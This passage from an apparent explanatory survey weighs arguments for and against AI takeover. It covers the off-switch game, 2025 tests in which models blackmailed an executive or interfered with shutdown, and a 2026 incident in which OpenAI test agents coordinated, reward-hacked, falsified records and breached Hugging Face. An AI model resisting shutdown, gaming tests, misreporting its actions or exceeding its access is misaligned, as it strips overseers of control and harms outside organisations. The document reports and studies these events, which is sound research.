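If the human always decides correctly, the robot gets *U* from waiting when *U* is positive, and 0 when it is negative. On average, waiting is at least as good as acting at once or switching itself off, and it is better whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

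The result depends on the robot treating her decision as information. If it thought the switch went off at random, like a power cut, waiting would never beat the better of its other two choices.

In the example of the purchasing agent's large order, worth 10 if welcome and −10 if not, the staff never made a mistake. Now suppose they judge the order wrongly with probability *e*, and let *p* be the agent's confidence that the order is good. If it waits, a good order goes through with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so it can expect

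10 × *p* × (1 − *e*) − 10 × (1 − *p*) × *e* = 10 × (*p* − *e*)

If the agent orders at once, it can expect 10 × (2*p* − 1). Waiting is better only when *e* is smaller than 1 − *p*, that is, when the staff make mistakes less often than the agent expects to make them itself. The table shows what happens when the staff are wrong 10% of the time.

| Agent's confidence that the order is good | Expected value of ordering at once | Expected value of waiting | Better choice |
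|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 6 | Wait |
| 90% | 8 | 8 | Either |
| 99% | 9.8 | 8.9 | Order at once |

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to control a superintelligence in this way, because it would presumably be right more often than people about many things and would know it. Higher stakes help somewhat. If a bad order were worth −100 instead of −10, an agent that was 99% confident should still wait unless the staff were wrong more than about 9% of the time.

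Ignoring people is not always bad for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. If the agent's confidence is justified, the hospital gains when the agent ignores the staff. The danger is an agent that is 99% confident and wrong, because it disables the off switch exactly when the staff need it.

Making the agent less confident can also make it less useful, because an agent that is unsure about everything keeps asking questions and gets little done. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the earlier result as a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality. Later researchers have tried to make the switch independent of this balance. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats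 shutdown as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task. "Non-Archimedean" means that one value completely outranks another, so no number of well-stocked wards could make up for ignoring the stop command. The agent must also not press the switch itself, and must still do its job well when nobody presses it.

The off-switch game shows that not every capable agent has a reason to resist being switched off. It gives much less reason for confidence about real systems, because companies do not build their models to keep an explicit estimate of what people want and update it when someone tries to switch them off.

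### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the most developed alternative to the takeover argument. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely. But they argue that control depends on power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors but far more powerful, because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they think the useful comparison is between an AI and people who have AI to help them.

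Proponents of the takeover argument mostly assume that a very capable system will gain power, and try to make sure it has good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from gaining power. They suggest giving each system access only to what its task requires, monitoring it, and installing automatic cut-outs like those that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast.

They also expect AI to be adopted slowly, because companies have to turn a new method into a product and organisations then have to change how they work. Electric generators brought factories little benefit for almost 40 years, until owners rebuilt the factories around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Caution slows adoption further in dangerous settings. One program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to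 infection, had learned to use whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics as a clue. It did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology they are adopting. It also argues that comparing AI with "people plus AI" makes the conclusion true by definition, because every improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the people. Chess players made a similar argument about people working with computers after Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. For years a human and a computer together could beat the computer alone, but by about 2013 the human no longer added anything.

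Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as a special case because, unlike most work, it rewards fast calculation. They think that in many other areas, trained people already perform close to the best possible level. As a test, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

The prediction about forecasting may turn out to be wrong. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Forecasting Research Institute has found that language models already forecast better than the median member of the public, and a simple extrapolation has them matching the best human forecasters by mid-2027.

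*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies of persuasion with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either a person or an AI, and then rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament among 1,154 people, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks to prepare and could win £1,000.

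Compared with the control group, the online workers moved opinion by 4.7 points, the tournament winners by 7.2, the debaters by 8.3 and the AI models by about 13. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant. In the first study a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In the last study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for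 the charity Save the Children.

The study does not refute the prediction in *AI as Normal Technology*. People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and many give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out about earlier tests. An AI trying to take control might need to talk an engineer into handing over a password, and no participant faced that kind of request. The participants had also agreed to a conversation, whereas an engineer can close the chat window. But the results count against the broader idea that skilled people are close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve. They also show that speed matters outside chess. A real system would have no reason to type slowly, and it could hold thousands of these conversations at once.

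The claim that intelligence is not power is harder to defend in computer security, where skill can turn into access within hours. Evaluators test this by giving a model a practice network and recording how far it gets without help. OpenAI reserves its highest risk level for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems with no human involved, and in September 2026 it placed GPT-6 Astra at that level. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, OpenAI said its models had used a previously unknown flaw in the attack on Hugging Face. Slow adoption offers little protection here, because an AI can attack organisations that haven't adopted it.

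Defenders can use AI too, as Hugging Face did. Platformer reports that its staff had to use Chinese models against the attack because American ones were too restricted. AI can help a company find and fix its own flaws before anyone exploits them, so better models do not necessarily favour the attacker. Controlling computers also does not give someone control of an army, or even of the electricity the computers run on. The step from breaking into computers to ruling a country remains the least supported part of the takeover argument.

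*AI as Normal Technology* has a large gap of its own because it explicitly leaves out military AI. A government might give AI direct access to physical power in its armed forces, and fear of falling behind a rival could overcome the usual caution.

### Chances to intervene

Even a powerful and misaligned system might fail to take control if people stepped in early enough. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects several versions of this objection. The psychologist Steven Pinker says the way to deal with a doomsday computer is simple: "don't build one." Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice such a machine and turn it off. By 2023, however, he was warning of an existential risk, mainly from misuse.

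In 2023, Blake Richards and three other AI researchers made the most detailed case that the takeover argument fails. They argued that a superintelligence would need people to run its power stations, make its chips and build its data centres, so it would have as much reason to preserve humans as humans have to preserve the plants that make oxygen. To do without people, it would need a fully automated economy. That would take a long time to build, and people could stop building it at any stage. They could also refuse to give the AI weapons.

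The value of having several safeguards depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose five checks each stop a dangerous system 80% of the time. If their failures are independent, all five fail only 0.03% of the time. But if there is also a 5% chance that the system can hide its aims from everyone, which would defeat all five checks at once, the total risk is about 5%, and a sixth check of the same kind would hardly change it. People who trust in intervention tend to think of the first calculation, while people who expect a takeover tend to think of the second.

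Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any check introduced after a superintelligence exists would work. They argue that it could earn money on financial markets, hack its way to whatever people refused to give it, and copy itself before anyone could turn it off. This follows easily from their definition of a superintelligence as far better than people at almost everything, including planning and manipulation. A critic who doubts that intelligence brings so much power will not accept their conclusion, so the objection that people could intervene partly depends on the objection that intelligence does not bring that much power.

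In practice, whether people can switch a system off depends on where it runs and who needs it. Shutting it down is easy if it runs only in its developer's data centre, someone notices the problem quickly, and that person has the authority to act. The hospital could switch off its purchasing agent on the first day and lose only some convenience.

An AI agent is harder to shut down if it has copied itself. If it had put 1,000 copies on different computers, and investigators had a 99% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all of them would be about 0.004%. However, the largest models need expensive specialised chips, which limits where copies can run and makes them easier to find. Dependence on an agent also makes it harder to shut down. If a hospital had relied on an agent instead of human buyers for ten years, it could still switch the agent off, but its wards would run out of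 supplies. Similarly, the people in charge of a power grid run by an AI system may decide that leaving the system on is less dangerous than switching it off.

Franzen adds that people would have other AI systems on their side, about as powerful as the hostile one. This would help a great deal if those systems were reliable, but they might have the same faults if a rival company had trained them by the same methods.

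The safest time to intervene is before anyone builds an AI capable of taking control. Swoboda and colleagues see two obstacles. People would have to recognise that a system was about to become dangerous, which is hard because new abilities have often surprised developers. They would also have to agree to stop, and no leading company paused when the Future of Life Institute asked for six months in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor are more confident about recognition. They argue that a robot that broke traffic laws because its owner wanted paperclips quickly would never get a more important job. They also regard deception as an engineering problem, and think AI can help to detect it. Their argument works well for clumsy systems, but less well for a system that behaves properly until it has the important job.

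The evidence on willingness to stop has shifted. The Associated Press reported that in September 2026 OpenAI paused the training of its latest models after its agents had probed US government websites. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that two members of Congress have introduced the Frontier Act, a bill that would let the government suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic danger. Companies will evidently stop sometimes, at least temporarily and after something has gone wrong. But a pause by one company does not bind its competitors, and the bill would apply only in the United States.

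### Which objections would be decisive

If superintelligence were impossible, the argument for a superintelligent takeover would fail, regardless of what goals an AI might have or whether people could switch it off. None of the critics has shown that it is impossible. LeCun claims much less, since he is trying to build human-level AI by another method. If he succeeded, people would still have to control it. Newport leaves open whether superintelligence is possible. If either is right about language models, the danger comes later. Thorstad's objection would also mainly delay the danger, by making a sudden jump in capability unlikely.

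The subgoal argument shows that capable systems can seek control even if nobody built in the wish for it, so the objection about domination is not decisive. Critics can still argue that developers can build systems that accept correction. This would lower the probability of a takeover to the extent that companies build such systems and nobody builds systems that don't accept correction.

If no AI could gain much more power than people who have AI of their own, a sudden takeover would fail even if the AI were superintelligent and had bad goals. This is the most ambitious of the objections, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Even if the objection holds, people could still lose control gradually by giving power away to AI. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* raises a version of this worry. When machines replaced muscle, people moved on to work that needed brains, and it is unclear what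 they would move on to if machines also took over most decisions.

To remove the risk of a takeover, intervention would have to work against every dangerous system that any developer ever builds. Otherwise, it only makes a takeover less likely.

Objections that only partly succeed can still lower the estimated risk substantially when combined. Carlsmith's original estimate of about 5% was the product of six probabilities. Someone who halved the probability that unsafe systems are much easier to build, because of the off-switch game, and the probability that a failure spreads to all of humanity, because of the limits on power, would get about 1.3%. Also halving the probability of serious damage, because people would step in, would bring the estimate to 0.6%. By Price's comparison with commercial aviation, even a 0.6% risk would be tens of thousands of times too high.

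## Whether AI systems already act beyond human control

Researchers can't observe how a superintelligence would behave, but they can test whether existing models work against the people in charge of them to reach a goal, and whether those people notice. In 2025 they tested this mainly in invented situations. Then, in July 2026, about 700 AI agents attacked a real company, though nobody had planned the attack.

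### The staged tests of 2025

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several companies. Each model handled the email of a fictional business. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and was going to shut the model down that afternoon. The researchers counted how often the model threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown. When the business had also abandoned the goal it first gave the model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

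When the researchers removed both the shutdown and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone, so the behaviour was a response to the situation. In one comparison, telling the model not to endanger people or use personal information as leverage cut the blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, which is still high for something the model had just been told not to do.

These figures do not measure how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. Anthropic knew of no real case, and its researchers had deliberately removed the harmless options. An inbox that contains a shutdown notice, an affair and little else also looks like a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is.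 But the researchers did not control which runs the model took to be real, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether models would resist being shut down. Its researchers gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would cause the computer to shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 of 100 when the researchers also told it to allow the shutdown. In a later paper covering more models, the highest rate of interference was 97%, and models resisted more when the researchers told them that they would never run again.

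Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubted that the models' resistance to shutdown had anything to do with a wish to survive. The models had conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. On this account, they resisted in order to finish the task, as the subgoal argument predicts. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda stated that the shutdown took priority even if problems remained unsolved, the models they tested stopped interfering. Palisade found, however, that some models sometimes interfered despite an explicit instruction not to.

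In July 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *Lessons from a Chimp*, which compares this kind of research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. When a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan, some researchers took this for a new compound word, but she may just have been naming the water and the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs copied his trainers'. Summerfield and colleagues argue that studies of AI "scheming" repeat the old mistakes by relying on striking anecdotes, often lacking proper comparisons, and using words such as "wants" or "pretends" for what may be a model following cues in its instructions.

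The complaint about anecdotes does not fit the Anthropic study well, since the study reported rates and included a version without the threat. The complaint about language fits better, because "blackmail" suggests a scheme, and a model trained on many thrillers may simply be continuing a familiar plot. That explanation is much harder to apply to the largest incident of 2026, which nobody had scripted.

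### Two months of warnings

The agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company ran the test in a closed environment meant to keep the agents off the internet, but without its usual safeguards, so that it could measure the most its models could do. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

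The trouble had started during training on 8 May, when OpenAI accidentally gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. The agent kept looking for a way to get them and tried to break into an internal server from which agents install software. Four days later another agent, which needed a different file, left a note on that server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May agents had used the server to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this activity.

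On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the server. OpenAI then found the intrusion, replaced the server with a clean one and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Its incident response leaders had not yet understood that the agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered.

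### The attack on Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the next six days from about 1,300 agents' records and more than 70,000 messages and files. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. The records include the text that each model wrote while working out what to do. Statements about what an agent "believed" or "wanted" are inferences from this text and the agent's actions.

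OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Late on 8 July, one concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for help on a new server. Within hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages, and about 1,200 eventually took part. They divided up the work, vetoed one another's plans and passed their notes to successors when their time was running out.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, which would have earned them full marks. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and inferred from it that a grader would check their records and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, the agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the grader they expected. This search led to the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

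OpenAI's explanation is simpler: the agents were cheating by looking for solutions online. There is evidence for both motives. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour by their main aim. It classified about 60% as trying to understand or reach the grading software, and roughly 30% as looking for solutions or other agents' records. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help and were looking for anything useful.

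On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials on the public internet and shared them. By the afternoon of 11 July agents were running their own commands on the company's servers, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator access to several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

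More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined the attack. Many wrote that it was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent, however, refused to take part. Another asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset, and a different agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get access). The investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that actually alerted one.

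The agents did not treat staying in operation as their main concern. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task or end their run, because the results would help the others. One went ahead after another agent told it to do so only if it accepted "permadeath". These agents often thought their own score was already lost, so they gave up little by volunteering. This counts against an inborn wish to survive, but it fits the subgoal argument, in which staying on is useful only while it serves the goal. That argument does not by itself explain why agents helped others to their own detriment. OpenAI thinks they carried over a habit from training, where working with other agents had been useful.

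At least 20% of the agents showed an interest in falsifying the records of their own actions. At least 96 succeeded, always in small trials that were easy to spot. The agents were trying to fool the imaginary grader, and the investigators found only rare, weak signs of agents hiding from people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the altered entries that Wijk and colleagues found in the transcripts OpenAI gave them.

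### How the attack ended

OpenAI did not stop the attack, because it did not know about it. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process probably ended their runs, but do not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Some of them noticed that their credentials no longer worked and waited for access to return. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and said it had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

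Meanwhile, agents were still active inside OpenAI, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a group of machines in its research infrastructure. In a separate run that day, agents based on a different model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to get back into the software server. An alert about unusual activity finally led OpenAI to investigate. The next day its staff stopped the test, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. When they contacted Hugging Face, they learned that both companies were investigating the same incident.

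OpenAI did not discover what its agents were doing until a week after the attack ended, more than three weeks after the first security alert. Once it knew, it could still contain them. It had to rebuild the affected systems, and by 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with that family of models, although staff found one more version in use on 29 July.

The investigators worked at OpenAI for only six days, and the records were far too long for them to read, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes, often took the point of view of the agents it was studying, and could have misled the investigators without their noticing. OpenAI also set the period they examined and could remove confidential details. These limits cast more doubt on claims that the agents rarely did something, such as hide from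 people, than on the basic facts, which OpenAI and Hugging Face confirmed.

### Other incidents of 2026

A few days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate*). By September, according to the Hindustan Times, it had disclosed four incidents, all in tests that had mistakenly given the model internet access. One model was supposed to attack a fictional company but reached a real business with a similar name, downloaded user data and deleted records. Another uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed. A third broke into unrelated accounts before stopping, and a fourth read someone's personal information after its attempts to abort failed.

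In the case involving a similar name, the model may have followed its instructions but acted on the wrong target. That is closer to an error than to misalignment, and a better barrier between the test and the internet would have prevented it. It is also mildly reassuring that one model backed off without anyone intervening, though only after it had done some damage.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in August on 122 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI had tried social engineering to get results. The Hindustan Times counted 19 recorded actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. These totals suggest that the restraint of the agent that vetoed an email in July is not dependable. They do not show that Mythos 5 is more inclined to manipulate people, since that also depends on how many runs each model had.

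On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that, during a training run on 17 October, an agent had written scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised address. The agent had been writing a document about health and fitness priorities. When its working memory filled up, it replaced the earlier text with a summary, which is a routine step. *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the summary was accurate, but that the agent then began looking for a script about vehicle costs, which nobody had mentioned, before it wrote the email scripts. It never ran them, and OpenAI's automatic monitoring found the case. The company suspects a side effect of training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read, but it is not sure. The behaviour looks more like confusion than a plan, and it is hard to call it reward hacking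 because nothing indicates that the agent would have gained a higher score.

### A takeover attempt without the ambition

Christiano thinks the attack on Hugging Face shows how an AI takeover could begin. In a summary published with Christiano, Wiblin says the attack followed "almost the same arc an AI takeover attempt would", though the agents had no ambition to take over. They could not reach their target score honestly, so they gained access, cooperated in large numbers, tampered with records and took over machines that were running their tests. Christiano expects more capable systems to go further for the same reason.

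Russell also sees a loss of control. He told the Hindustan Times summit that OpenAI had lost "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure" to its agents, and that something similar could easily happen in financial markets. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one people get. OpenAI also called it a "warning shot for us and the world", according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

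### A badly run test

Others attribute the breach to how OpenAI set up and supervised the test. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write that company's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it mapped out what it could do. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others.

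California sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of testing, without proper oversight, models it knew to be dangerous. According to Inc. Russia, the complaint mentions at least 80 incidents, and OpenAI responded that all large AI developers face such risks and that the suit singles out one. In Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, the security expert Bruce Schneier says that whoever releases an AI agent should answer for the harm it causes.

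The best evidence for this reading is which tasks the agents discussed. According to OpenAI's records, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. The company calls the incident a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents in.

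After the incident, OpenAI ran preliminary experiments to measure how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. The rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. Instructions also had a large effect in the staged tests of 2025.

A hundredfold reduction may still be too small when a company runs many agents. If each of 20,000 agents has a 1% chance of breaking out under a test's bare instructions and a 0.01% chance under the better ones, the expected number of breakouts falls from 200 to 2, but the chance of at least one is still about 86%. One agent can also influence many others. In July, the message board grew from one agent's request for help, and hundreds of agents copied a single discovery.

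### What each reading predicts

Supporters of the two readings agree on more than they sometimes suggest. Reward hacking is the mechanism in Christiano's argument, so he can accept that the agents were only trying to get a good score, and also that OpenAI's security was poor. The two sides disagree about whether such behaviour will fade as companies repair their tests or become more dangerous as models improve.

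If bad tests and weak security are the main cause, incidents should occur mostly where tasks are impossible, safeguards are disabled or agents are accidentally given internet access. Incidents should become rare once companies correct these faults, even as models become more capable. Agents should also stop when the task ends or when somebody withdraws their access. Most of what happened in 2026 fits this explanation, including Anthropic's four cases and the agents that waited after Hugging Face had locked them out.

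If Christiano is right, repairs will help for a while, but models will learn to cheat in ways people do not catch. The attempts should then grow in scale, reach well-secured systems and increasingly involve deceiving people or keeping them from interfering. According to Veiga, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar forecast in September, warning that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

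Some of OpenAI's findings about training support Christiano. When the company reviewed the research model's training runs, it found that cheating had increased as training went on. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing it, but obtained the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded the result. In one of these runs, attempts to probe forbidden parts of the computer environment also increased, as did the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents. OpenAI had not intended to reward any of this. It says it patches the vast majority of the tricks it sees, but it found these only when it reviewed the runs after the attack.

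Developers also cannot simply stop setting impossible tasks. OpenAI admits that it struggles to ensure that every problem has a proper solution at the scale of its training, and ordinary work also includes impossible tasks. If a hospital asks its AI purchasing agent for a type of glove that no supplier has available, the agent should report that it has failed. An agent that has learned never to give up might instead look for a way into a supplier's reserved stock.

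Whether security counts as "weak" also depends on who is attacking. The agents used previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Better barriers would have stopped or at least slowed these agents, but developers would have to keep improving the barriers as fast as the models improve at finding flaws.

### From these systems to a superintelligence

The events of 2026 show that current agents can knowingly go beyond their instructions, cooperate in the hundreds and damage an outside company before their developer notices. This settles one of the smaller disputes, over whether such behaviour occurs without researchers scripting it. OpenAI lost control of its agents by the UN panel's definition, but probably not by the stricter one in Bengio and colleagues' safety report, because rebuilding part of a research system is expensive but far from the report's threshold of "extremely costly or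 impossible".

The implications for a system that could win a conflict with people are much less clear. The agents at OpenAI showed no interest in taking over, but this is only moderately reassuring, because their task ended within days and lasting control would have done little for them. A system with a longer task might have more use for it. Their success against one company also does not show that a later system would want control of a country or be able to get it. Hugging Face locked the agents out without the armed forces that a country has.

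The agents did not try to deceive people, which can also be interpreted in two ways. They may have had no inclination to do so, or no reason to, since they were thinking about an automatic grader and nobody was watching them closely. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how the behaviour arose in training. To find out, researchers would need to run the same models on possible and impossible tasks, with and without supervision, and repeat the comparison as models improve.

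Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI will give four outside research organisations access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems in a pilot programme. One of them, Apollo Research, will look for signs that models sabotage their developers' work or hide what they are doing. Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or trade secrets.

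## How interviews explain the argument

Far more people have probably heard Hinton or Russell describe this danger in a broadcast than will read an incident report. The format affects what they hear, because the speaker has a few minutes, has to follow the host's questions and often faces no critic. Broadcasters were already explaining versions of the idea when the world had only a handful of computers.

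### Turing and Hawking on the BBC

On 15 May 1951 BBC radio broadcast Alan Turing's talk *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951) on the Third Programme, a service for serious music, literature and ideas. Its programmes typically had an audience of around 90,000, according to Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*. Turing was the third of five computing pioneers to speak in the series. The others mostly described what computers did and reassured listeners that these were not the "electronic brains" of the newspapers, but Turing thought computers might one day deserve that name.

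Turing spent most of his 20 minutes explaining why. A digital computer with enough storage and the right program can imitate any other calculating machine, so if the brain is a calculating machine, a computer could imitate it too. Nobody yet knew how to write the program, but Turing thought people could give a machine orders without understanding the consequences, much as they can plant a seed without understanding how it germinates. This fairly describes how developers now train AI models.

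Turing raised the danger only near the end of the talk, when he discussed why many people dislike the idea of a thinking machine. If it could think better than people, he asked, "then where should we be?" He said people would feel greatly humbled even if they kept such machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments", as they would if pigs or rats overtook them. The talk is more about people losing rank than losing control. Turing allowed that turning off the power might work, and he gave no reason why a machine would try to take control.

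Turing went further in another talk that year, saying that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control, as in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. Russell cites this in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* to answer people who think the warnings are meant to raise the value of AI companies. Turing can't have had that motive, since he spoke before the industry existed, though this doesn't show that he was right.

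The physicist Stephen Hawking gave a much blunter warning in December 2014. The BBC had asked him about the new system he used to speak, which learned to predict his next word. He replied that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race", according to its article *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. He said such an AI would redesign itself faster and faster, and humans could not compete because they evolve slowly. This is a brief description of recursive self-improvement, but he did not explain why the AI would be competing with people.

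For balance, the BBC quoted Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot. He believed people would stay in charge for "a decently long time", but that nobody could know whether a machine smarter than people would help them, ignore them or destroy them. He thought the danger was further off than Hawking did and that the outcome would probably be good, but he did not reject Hawking's warning.

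### Hinton on PBS, question by question

Hinton gave PBS viewers a fuller argument in May 2023. The host, Geoff Bennett, asked him eleven questions, and the transcript that Bennett and Cuevas published takes a few minutes to read.

Hinton began with other risks, including fake news, political polarisation and unemployment, before turning to takeover, the one he wanted to discuss. Viewers therefore knew that takeover was one danger among several and that he had chosen to focus on it. But he mentioned bias and discrimination only as things other people talk about, and gave no example of either.

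Bennett then asked how human and machine intelligence compare. Hinton said that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and the AI systems of the time had only about a trillion, yet those systems could learn far more than any one person knows. To him, this suggested that they had a better way of learning. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the systems were trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, which may by itself explain the difference.

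When Bennett asked what such systems would do, Hinton said they could easily manipulate people. He compared this to a parent asking a two-year-old whether it wants peas or cauliflower. The child eats a vegetable because it doesn't realise that it can refuse both. He added that someone can invade a building in Washington without going there, by manipulating other people, an apparent reference to the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. The Washington example answers an objection many viewers would have had, that a computer program can't physically do anything.

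Bennett then asked why an AI would want to manipulate people, and whether that would require sentience. Hinton set sentience aside and gave the example of someone who wants to get to the airport and so adopts the subgoal of finding a taxi. An AI that can set its own subgoals would notice that having more control helps with almost any goal, so it might seek control in order to do what people had asked.

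The taxi example conveys the core of the subgoal argument in a few words. But most people pursue their goals within limits, and a late traveller does not steal an ambulance just because it would be faster. Viewers heard no explanation of why an AI would not learn to do the same.

Later, Bennett raised the criticism that such warnings distract from misinformation, fraud and discrimination. Hinton replied that those problems were very important and that people should work on them too. He only wanted to add another threat, which he thought countries could cooperate on. This was more generous than what he had said on CNN three days earlier, when he ranked the dangers and angered Whittaker. But he did not say whether a news programme with ten minutes for AI could cover this threat without dropping another subject. He was clearer about how to divide money at the end, when he proposed spending roughly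 as much on controlling AI and limiting its bad side effects as on making it more powerful.

The table compares what he said with the five premises of the takeover argument.

| Premise | What PBS viewers heard |
|---|---|
| Companies will build AI much more capable than people that pursues goals | People will probably have it "quite soon" |
| Training does not reliably produce the intended goals | Almost nothing; the goal in his example is "perfectly reasonable" |
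| Control is useful for most goals | The airport example |
| A very capable AI could get control | It could manipulate people as adults manipulate small children |
| People may have no chance to correct a failure | Asked whether there was any coming back, he said he didn't know |

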